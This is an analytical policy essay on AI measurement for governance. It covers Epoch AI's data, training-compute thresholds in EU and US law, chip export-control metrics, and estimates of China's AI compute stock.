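Epoch AI tries hard to be acceptable to everyone. According to *Making sense of AI*, it aims for a shared scientific foundation that is neutral to any agenda. It makes no official policy recommendations, and its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society. One co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and another left to start Mechanize, which aims to help AI automate work.

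In Epoch's 2025 survey, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI called Epoch "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles. Epoch chose which answers to publish, and those camps are much closer to each other than the US and Chinese governments are.

Funding can damage this trust. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that if governments did not measure AI, companies would probably pay for measurement that served their own interests. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. It later called this a mistake and acknowledged that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Epoch has since promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to offer all AI companies equal access.

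Parties readily accept figures that don't hurt their interests. The test is whether a company or government will accept an outside estimate that counts against it, for example by complying with a rule because Epoch's figure puts it over the limit. A few clear cases of this would be better evidence than any number of testimonials.

### Premise 5: the figures must be public

Some researchers would rather have companies report to governments in confidence. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell only governments about their training methods, data and compute, including for upcoming training runs. Developers would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, vetted independent experts and any other developers that share theirs.

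*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. Whittlestone and Clark take a middle position. They want governments to hold the core datasets and give outsiders access where needed, while keeping some security information classified.

Confidential reporting has advantages. A regulator can demand exact figures, punish companies for false ones, and learn about a training run before it starts, whereas outsiders usually have to estimate the compute afterwards. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from people who might misuse them. If only one government needs to act and it is competent, confidential figures are better than published estimates.

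Kolt and colleagues want the information to go to competent officials, meaning officials with secure systems, technical knowledge, legal authority and independence. They accept, though, that governments will need a lot of time and talent to build this up.

Reporting duties can also disappear when governments change. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the federal government information about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though a duty set by statute would have been harder to undo. Whittlestone and Clark worried that indexes run by think tanks might not last as long as functions that governments are obliged to perform, but in this case Epoch's database outlasted the government's reporting rule.

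Confidential figures are least useful when several parties have to act together. A Chinese official cannot check a confidential filing in Washington and has good reason to doubt any summary the US government releases. Rival companies and voters cannot check the filing either. All of them can examine the method behind a published estimate, and each knows that the others can too. This shared knowledge matters in the theory of how states reach agreement.

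Two governments could instead exchange confidential figures directly. The United States and Russia did this under the New START nuclear treaty, giving each other detailed data on their forces that they mostly kept from the public. A government can also collect figures in confidence and publish only the totals, as statistical agencies do. Publication therefore isn't necessary for a deal between two states, but it becomes more useful as the number of parties grows, especially if some are companies. If agreements among many parties have worked just as well on confidential exchanges alone, that claim is wrong.

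### Premise 6: the gain exceeds the harm

The same figures that could help rivals agree on limits also show a company how far behind it is and investors where the money is going. Epoch's clients in 2025 included the UK AI Security Institute and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

Epoch AI does not claim to have weighed these effects against each other. Sevilla says he believes people will make better decisions on average if they collectively know more about AI, and he accepts that many of Epoch's projects may help advance the technology. He could be right about decisions even if publication does harm overall, because competitors with better information can each choose well for themselves and leave everyone worse off, like the two firms that each decline to pay for a dataset.

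Comparing the benefits of publication with its harms would require enough cases in which a published figure clearly changed what a company spent or what a government did. Historical evidence is also needed to determine whether publication has sped up the race.

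## Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have already written one kind of trend data, training compute, into binding rules. A compute threshold attaches a legal duty or presumption to any model trained with more than a stated number of operations. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. These laws are a fair test of whether rivals can operate under a rule based on a shared measure, because the companies they cover compete with one another and mostly keep their training compute secret.

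### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, when they pose a "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these would be hard for officials to measure for every new release, *Article 51*, published online by the official AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has them if its training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

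The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* lays down most of what happens next:

1. The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and supplies the information that shows this.
2. It can argue in the same notification that the model is not a systemic risk after all. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines expect the argument to rest on what the model can do.
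3. If the argument fails, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
4. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can act on a model whose provider never sent a notification. An outside estimate, such as one from Epoch, has no legal force, but it can give the Commission a reason to ask for a company's records.

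The presumption has diverged from the definition it is meant to implement, because "high-impact" is relative to the most advanced models, whereas the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is fixed. A model trained with 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is far from the most advanced, so its provider would have a good case for an exemption. The provider would still have to make that case in writing, and the Commission would have to review it.

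A lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had counted at least 201 such models, and another 126 that might qualify. Their providers have lighter duties, mainly to document the model and publish a summary of its training data.

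The EU's rules on AI models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

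### Thresholds in the United States

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Its reporting requirement started at 10²⁶ training operations for most models and at 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Biological models are far smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would have missed them. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

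No publicly known model crossed the general threshold while the order was in force. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first such model in its data. President Trump had revoked the order in January. The order also covered companies that were only planning such models, so some may still have filed reports.

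The order left the details to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster of that size, about 100,000 H100s, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days at 35% utilisation, so the two thresholds would cover much the same companies. The department never finished the rule. A separate Biden rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, also used 10²⁶ operations to define which models would face export controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the framework.

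States have since filled part of the gap. California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

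A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the total. Its requirements are lighter than SB 1047's and mostly concern disclosure, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test makes the law easier to apply, since a company's revenue is much easier to establish than its training compute.

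New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a compute threshold.

### What the public gets to see

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | List of systemic-risk models, summaries of training data | Notifications, training compute, other technical documentation |
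| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Nothing | Training plans, security measures, safety test results |
| Commerce Department rule (never finished) | 10²⁶ | Nothing | Quarterly reports |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety frameworks, a report on each new model | Incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety frameworks | Incident reports |

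None of these rules requires a developer to publish a model's training compute. In the EU, the provider records the figure in its technical documentation and gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request. *Article 52*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, with an exception for trade secrets. Outsiders could infer from the list that a model probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but not how much more.

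Similarly, a company that publishes a safety framework under California's SB 53 reveals that it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ operations. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will also publish an anonymized yearly summary of incident reports.

A journalist or rival company that suspects a developer should have notified the Commission but didn't can rely only on outsiders' estimates of training compute. The Commission could help, without exposing anyone's secrets, by publishing how many models fall in each range of compute.

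### Did Epoch's data set these numbers?

People often credit Epoch AI's data with setting these thresholds. The public drafting record does not show this.

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 placed duties on all developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and contained no compute threshold. Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission added the 10²⁵ threshold in closed talks that ended in December 2023. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an unofficial copy of the agreed text, includes the threshold but gives no reason for it. The preamble to the final Act explains why compute is a useful approximation of capability, but not why the threshold is 10²⁵ rather than, for example, 10²⁴.

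The Commission came closest to explaining the threshold after the deal, when it told the public that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had never published GPT-4's training compute, so somebody must have estimated it or been told. The figure could have come from Epoch's estimate, from an official's own calculation using the same secondhand figures, or from OpenAI privately.

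Other evidence indicates that Epoch became formally involved after the decision. According to the editors of the study by Erben and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre began a study of the rules for general-purpose models only after the December 2023 deal. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the resulting report with three others. He also co-wrote the later study by Erben and colleagues, which states only that negotiators "likely" chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time. If Epoch's data had settled the number, a team that includes its director would probably have been more definite.

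The American order gives no reason for choosing 10²⁶ or 10²³. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticised the American and European thresholds for lacking a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues reply to many of her points, but they agree that regulators should explain their reasoning.

Epoch's influence on the debate about changing the thresholds is much better documented. Nearly every count and forecast of models above a threshold uses Epoch's database, and its director helped write the advice the Commission received.

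### Why a fixed number goes out of date

If the compute used for frontier models grows fivefold a year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

The largest known training runs have roughly kept to this pace. They grew tenfold in 19 months, from about 5×10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 to about 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025. The largest known run was about 50 times the threshold when the EU rules became enforceable.

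The number of models above the threshold is also growing. Epoch had found 33 by mid-2025, but such a count involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It put six of the models between 1.0×10²⁵ and 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, so close to the threshold that an ordinary error could move them below it. It gave no figure for eight others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

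In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various training-compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the total computing power for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers will use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they find in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest.

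| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| One-tenth of the largest run to date | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 |

The forecast could be too high for the EU because it includes models released only in China, models that were on the market before the rules applied, and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It could be too low because the law may treat some existing models modified by other companies as new ones, and because Epoch's database includes only notable models, leaving out many small ones.

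Epoch AI published a projection a month later, using a different method. It expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. A constant growth rate between Epoch's two central figures gives about 120 models at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is only modest evidence for either forecast, because both draw on the same database.

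A regulator can respond by hiring more staff or by raising the threshold. Raising it once, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, would give the regulator about 1.4 more years.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A relative threshold is set as a fraction of the largest training run so far rather than as a fixed number of operations, so the law doesn't need repeated changes. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, a threshold of one-tenth would now be about 5×10²⁵ FLOP.

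A threshold set relative to the largest model is attractive because the number of models above it stays steady, at around 15 a year in Kumar and Manning's table. Developers have more compute to use each year, but a model also needs more compute to come within a factor of ten of the largest. The count would rise only if more companies could afford to train near the frontier.

A threshold tied to the largest training run requires someone to know how large that run was. If the law relied on public estimates, errors in those estimates would carry over into the threshold. A leading developer could also announce an unusually large run, which would raise the threshold and free its own smaller models from regulation. Erben and colleagues warn about this kind of strategic disclosure. The Commission could instead use confidential notifications and publish only the resulting threshold, but then companies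 could not check it. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because training runs take two to six months and a company could start one without knowing whether the finished model would be covered.

Another objection is that a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Erben and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that society can adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models to help defend against it. But adaptation takes work, and it is not guaranteed to keep pace with the frontier.

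As a compromise, Erben and colleagues advise raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, while a permanent expert body follows developments between reviews. The goal would be to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators would publish the expected range of future thresholds so that developers could plan. Since training compute roughly doubles every six months, each new threshold would have to allow for a doubling before the next review.

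On Epoch's central estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 in mid-2025, plus up to eight more models without figures. That total of two to ten is fewer than the study was aiming for. Kumar and Manning's median projection is that 81 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. The 10²⁶ figure would therefore be about right for only a short time, and the study's advice depends much more on the reviews than on the number. More frequent reviews would also increase the demand for data like Epoch's, but the reasoning for them is sound.

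### Is compute a good proxy for capability?

Training compute is the only threshold measure that a developer can calculate before the model exists. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and a developer can design or prompt a model to do badly on them. A cost threshold would require agreement on whether to include salaries and failed experiments. It would also need adjusting for falling prices, since Erben and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year. They estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million, which is enough to exclude most universities and small companies.

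*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends the threshold only as a filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. On that view, a threshold has to be easy to apply and miss few dangerous models, but it does not have to measure danger. The main objections are about the dangerous models it misses.

**Algorithmic efficiency.** *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that improvements in the algorithms behind language models are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Over the 32 months between the EU deal and the start of enforcement, this comes to a factor of about 12:

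2^(32/9) ≈ 12

A developer could then match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from late 2023 with roughly 8×10²³ FLOP. A threshold meant to catch every model above a given capability level should therefore have fallen about twelvefold, while one meant to catch the frontier should have risen at least tenfold. Much of the argument about whether 10²⁵ is too high or too low is a disagreement about which of these purposes the law has.

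Compute thresholds can miss capable models such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the parameter method, that took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch places above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues reply that compute thresholds should track only the frontier, and that the Commission can use its power to designate smaller models individually. They also observe that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models, so new capabilities still appear first in the largest runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that this gives society time to prepare before those capabilities spread to smaller developers. The reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the Commission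 using its designation power case by case. The efficiency objection is much weaker if the Commission designates capable models below the threshold soon after their release. If it never does, Newsom's worry about a false sense of security also applies to Europe.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the compute used to train the large model. This rule is practical for accounting, but under it a very capable distilled model can stay far below the threshold.

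The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a better approach by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The Commission's guidelines have a similar rule at the lower threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, they count a smaller variant as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did. Such a rule works only if the company distilling a model knows the status of the original, which may belong to a competitor. A complete public list of models above the threshold would give companies that information.

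A reasoning model's ability depends partly on how much compute it uses at inference time, when it answers a question. With enough of it, a smaller model can match a larger one that answers immediately. Erben and colleagues consider inference compute outside the scope of thresholds for developers, because the companies and people using the model decide how much to use. They would count it only when it is part of training.

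This reply settles who is responsible for the spending, but not whether training compute still indicates what a model can do. The study acknowledges that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning restores some of the correlation, because reasoning models acquire much of their skill that way. But the objection will become harder to answer if developers find ways to teach these skills with less compute. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers could keep improving old models with little additional compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

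### Checking what developers declare

A threshold that depends on companies' own figures gives them a reason to understate their compute or omit a training run. Erben and colleagues consider several ways to check those figures.

| Check | What the regulator would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two calculations | Compare the provider's hardware and parameter figures, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report | A dishonest provider can make the two agree |
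| Cloud records | Ask cloud companies how much computing a customer used | Gives only an upper limit, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe |
| Customer identification | Make cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do | Needs cooperation from other countries |
| Map of large clusters | Track who owns them, using public reports, mandatory disclosure or satellite images | Shows who could train a large model, not who did |
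| Test scores | Look for models that do unusually well for their declared compute | An efficient model looks the same as a false report |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report violations | Somebody has to come forward |

Epoch already maps large data centres and estimates models' compute from their test scores, so its public data could give inspectors leads that do not depend on what companies tell them. The leads would be rough, particularly those from test scores, because Epoch does not trust that method for reasoning models. Certainty would require access to the hardware. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read, but Erben and colleagues note that the technology does not exist yet.

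A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but the Act does not specify when a company "knows" this. Erben and colleagues place that moment shortly before the main training run, when the company commits its hardware. They recommend a short notice then, a fuller one after training and another when the model is finished. An early notice gives the Commission time to prepare, but the provider cannot yet show what the model can do, so it has little evidence to contest the presumption.

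### What the Commission has done

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole. By July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on a possible update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Epoch estimates that two models from the French company Mistral were trained with 1.1×10²⁵ and 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover either.

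The proposal also had support from experts with no company interest at stake, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who favoured revising the threshold and having a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

In early February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note also postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which would increase reliance on the compute threshold. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had asked for a change and tens of models were about to cross it.

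The threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the AI Act Service Desk's text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments. The Commission therefore began enforcement six days later with the number negotiators had agreed in December 2023. A delegated act normally takes effect only after the Parliament and the member states have had three months to object, so even a change adopted on the first day of enforcement would not have applied before November.

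## Chip performance and national compute stocks in export controls

Developers keep their training compute secret, but chipmakers publish the speed of their chips to attract buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has used those published speeds to decide which AI chips companies need a licence to sell to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, says they restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips critical for military advantage. Judging whether the rules work requires an estimate of China's compute stock, meaning all the AI computing capacity it owns or can use, which is much harder to establish than the speed of a chip.

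### How the rules measure a chip

The main unit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by the bit length offsets the extra speed that chips gain with shorter numbers. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

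Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 mm² of silicon, so its density is about 19.4. If TPP were the only limit, a buyer could get around it by linking many small, advanced chips that each fell below the limit. With a density limit too, the chips still allowed do less computation per square millimetre, so the buyer needs more silicon and usually more electricity to reach the same total.

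### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that reached both 4,800 TPP and 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on its links to other chips. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, had 4,992 TPP and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

A chip below either limit was legal, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with full arithmetic speed and links of 400 GB/s. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted them.

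In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed limit with one on performance density (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). The agency also created a lower tier of chips that companies could sell to China only after notifying BIS, which might then require a licence.

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
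| Notification | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was a cut-down H100 with the same area of silicon. Nvidia lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9 TPP per mm²

The H20 was therefore 32 TPP, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 limit. It was above the 1,600 limit, but that limit applied only to chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia could sell the H20 without notifying BIS. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s.

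| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

With a published measure, Nvidia, its competitors and BIS could all do the same calculation for the H20 and agree on the answer, as the argument for shared quantities predicts. But Nvidia could also use the measure to work out exactly how fast a legal chip could be. Vaguer limits would be harder to design around, but also harder for honest exporters to follow.

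### The dispute over memory

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's but gave it faster memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits inference because the chip has to read every active parameter of the model to produce one token.

An H100 can read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters about 48 times a second, so it can give a single user about 48 tokens a second. An H20 can give that user about 57. Generating 57 tokens a second requires about 8 trillion operations a second, at two operations per parameter per token, which is less than 3% of what the H20 can do.

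The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because reading the parameters once can then produce a token for each user. In this simplified example, the H20 would run out of arithmetic capacity at about 37 users and the H100 at almost 300. Long conversations make memory bandwidth matter more again, because the chip also has to read each user's stored context separately.

ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference and says this is a weakness of counting in H100-equivalents. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that the controls focused on training hardware and overlooked inference, which has become more important as models reason at length and work as agents. The argument is strongest for long, agentic workloads, but the H20's slow arithmetic is a handicap for training.

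In December 2024, BIS began to control memory directly by adding high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that chipmakers place beside an AI processor, to the list of controlled goods (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to sell China the H20, whose TPP had not changed, or any chip with comparable memory or link speed.

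### The 2026 rule on H200 sales

In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and faster memory. A rule the following month let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consider such sales case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Regulators set both limits a little above the figures for AMD's MI325X, the fastest existing chip they meant to include.

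ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the main conditions for exporting the chips. The exporter must show that the sale does not disadvantage American buyers, the customer must have procedures for complying with export controls, and the chips must go through independent testing in the United States.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had argued against selling H200 chips to China. It estimated that Chinese developers could use them to build supercomputers similar in performance to the best American ones, at about 50% higher cost. It also said that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until late 2027.

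So far, the rule has had little direct effect on China's compute stock. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but that none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If all the approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added about a third to ChinaTalk's April estimate of China's total compute. Counting licences instead of deliveries would therefore have shown a large increase that had not happened.

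### A different unit gives a different trend

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, Epoch AI's measure of how many requests a chip can serve at once. The world's inference capacity doubled about every five and a half months, while compute took almost nine months to double, based on the growth rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

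A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that the total inference capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The test workload is an agent with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, so performance depends heavily on memory. On this workload, Epoch rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times an H200, far more than its advantage in arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips, which include the GB300, provide about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but only 50% of its peak compute.

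The index is calculated from chip specifications and does not account for software quality. When Epoch compared it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The trend is unaffected if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but the 4.6-fold figure is too high if newer chips fall further short because their software is less mature.

Growth in the stock of inference capacity will probably slow in any case. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions are growing more slowly than the stock. Epoch rates Nvidia's next major chip at only about 2.2 times the GB300.

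The choice of unit also affects the comparison between countries. ChinaTalk converts the 1.5 million H20s that China bought to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each H20 as one H100, which is reasonable for some inference work, would raise China's legal imports from about 460,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The same change would also raise the American total, because US companies own many Blackwell chips. China could therefore have more inference capacity than the usual figures suggest and still have a smaller share of the world total.

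TPP remains the better unit for a licensing rule because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet. The index depends on a choice of workload, which Nvidia could dispute and which will need updating as people use AI differently. But TPP alone is misleading for judging what China can do with its chips. The 2026 rule limits both TPP and memory bandwidth, a sensible compromise that still uses only published specifications.

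### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies get computing power by buying foreign chips legally, obtaining smuggled ones, making their own, and renting capacity in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's April 2026 article estimated the amount from each source separately, in H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
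| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. If the errors are independent, all four estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a true 90% range would be narrower. The middle figure could still be badly wrong if the method leaves something out.

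**Legal imports** are the most reliable part because researchers can work from the sellers' accounts. H20s make up about half of them by TPP.

Smuggled chips are much harder to count. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. For 2025, it ran a simulation like the one Epoch uses for TPU sales, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk had raised that median by 30%, from 240,000, after news of a criminal case alleging that Supermicro executives plotted to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

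Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts this at roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented compute, so Epoch was probably counting only chips inside China.

Trade statistics are a useful check because two governments record the same shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but legal trade can also produce gaps, for example when customs offices classify goods differently.

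Most Chinese-made AI chips come from Huawei, whose Ascend chips account for more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's figure. The supply is growing, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches about the same figure for 2026 under assumptions meant to favour Huawei. Outsiders have done little testing of Huawei's chips, so the listed speeds may also overstate their value.

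Rented compute is the most uncertain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially, but the number Chinese companies use is unknown. None of the four largest American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served companies based in China.

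ChinaTalk also approached the total from the other direction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates the computing power that China's AI services and training need, using these steps:

1. Serving users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Inference chips work at about 55% of capacity, so this requires about 431,000 of them.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.
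4. If only 20% of all China's chips are working at a given moment, the total is 558,000 / 0.20, or about 2.8 million.

The demand-side estimate of 2.8 million was made without knowledge of the other estimate, and the two are strikingly close. But it is inversely proportional to the 20% used in the last step, which is based on conversations and a commonly cited range of 10–30%. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The demand-side method therefore provides almost no independent support for 2.8 million over, say, 4 million.

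### Official figures and newer estimates

China's government publishes a national compute total, but according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), the United States does not, mainly because private companies own most of its computing infrastructure and measure it by different standards.

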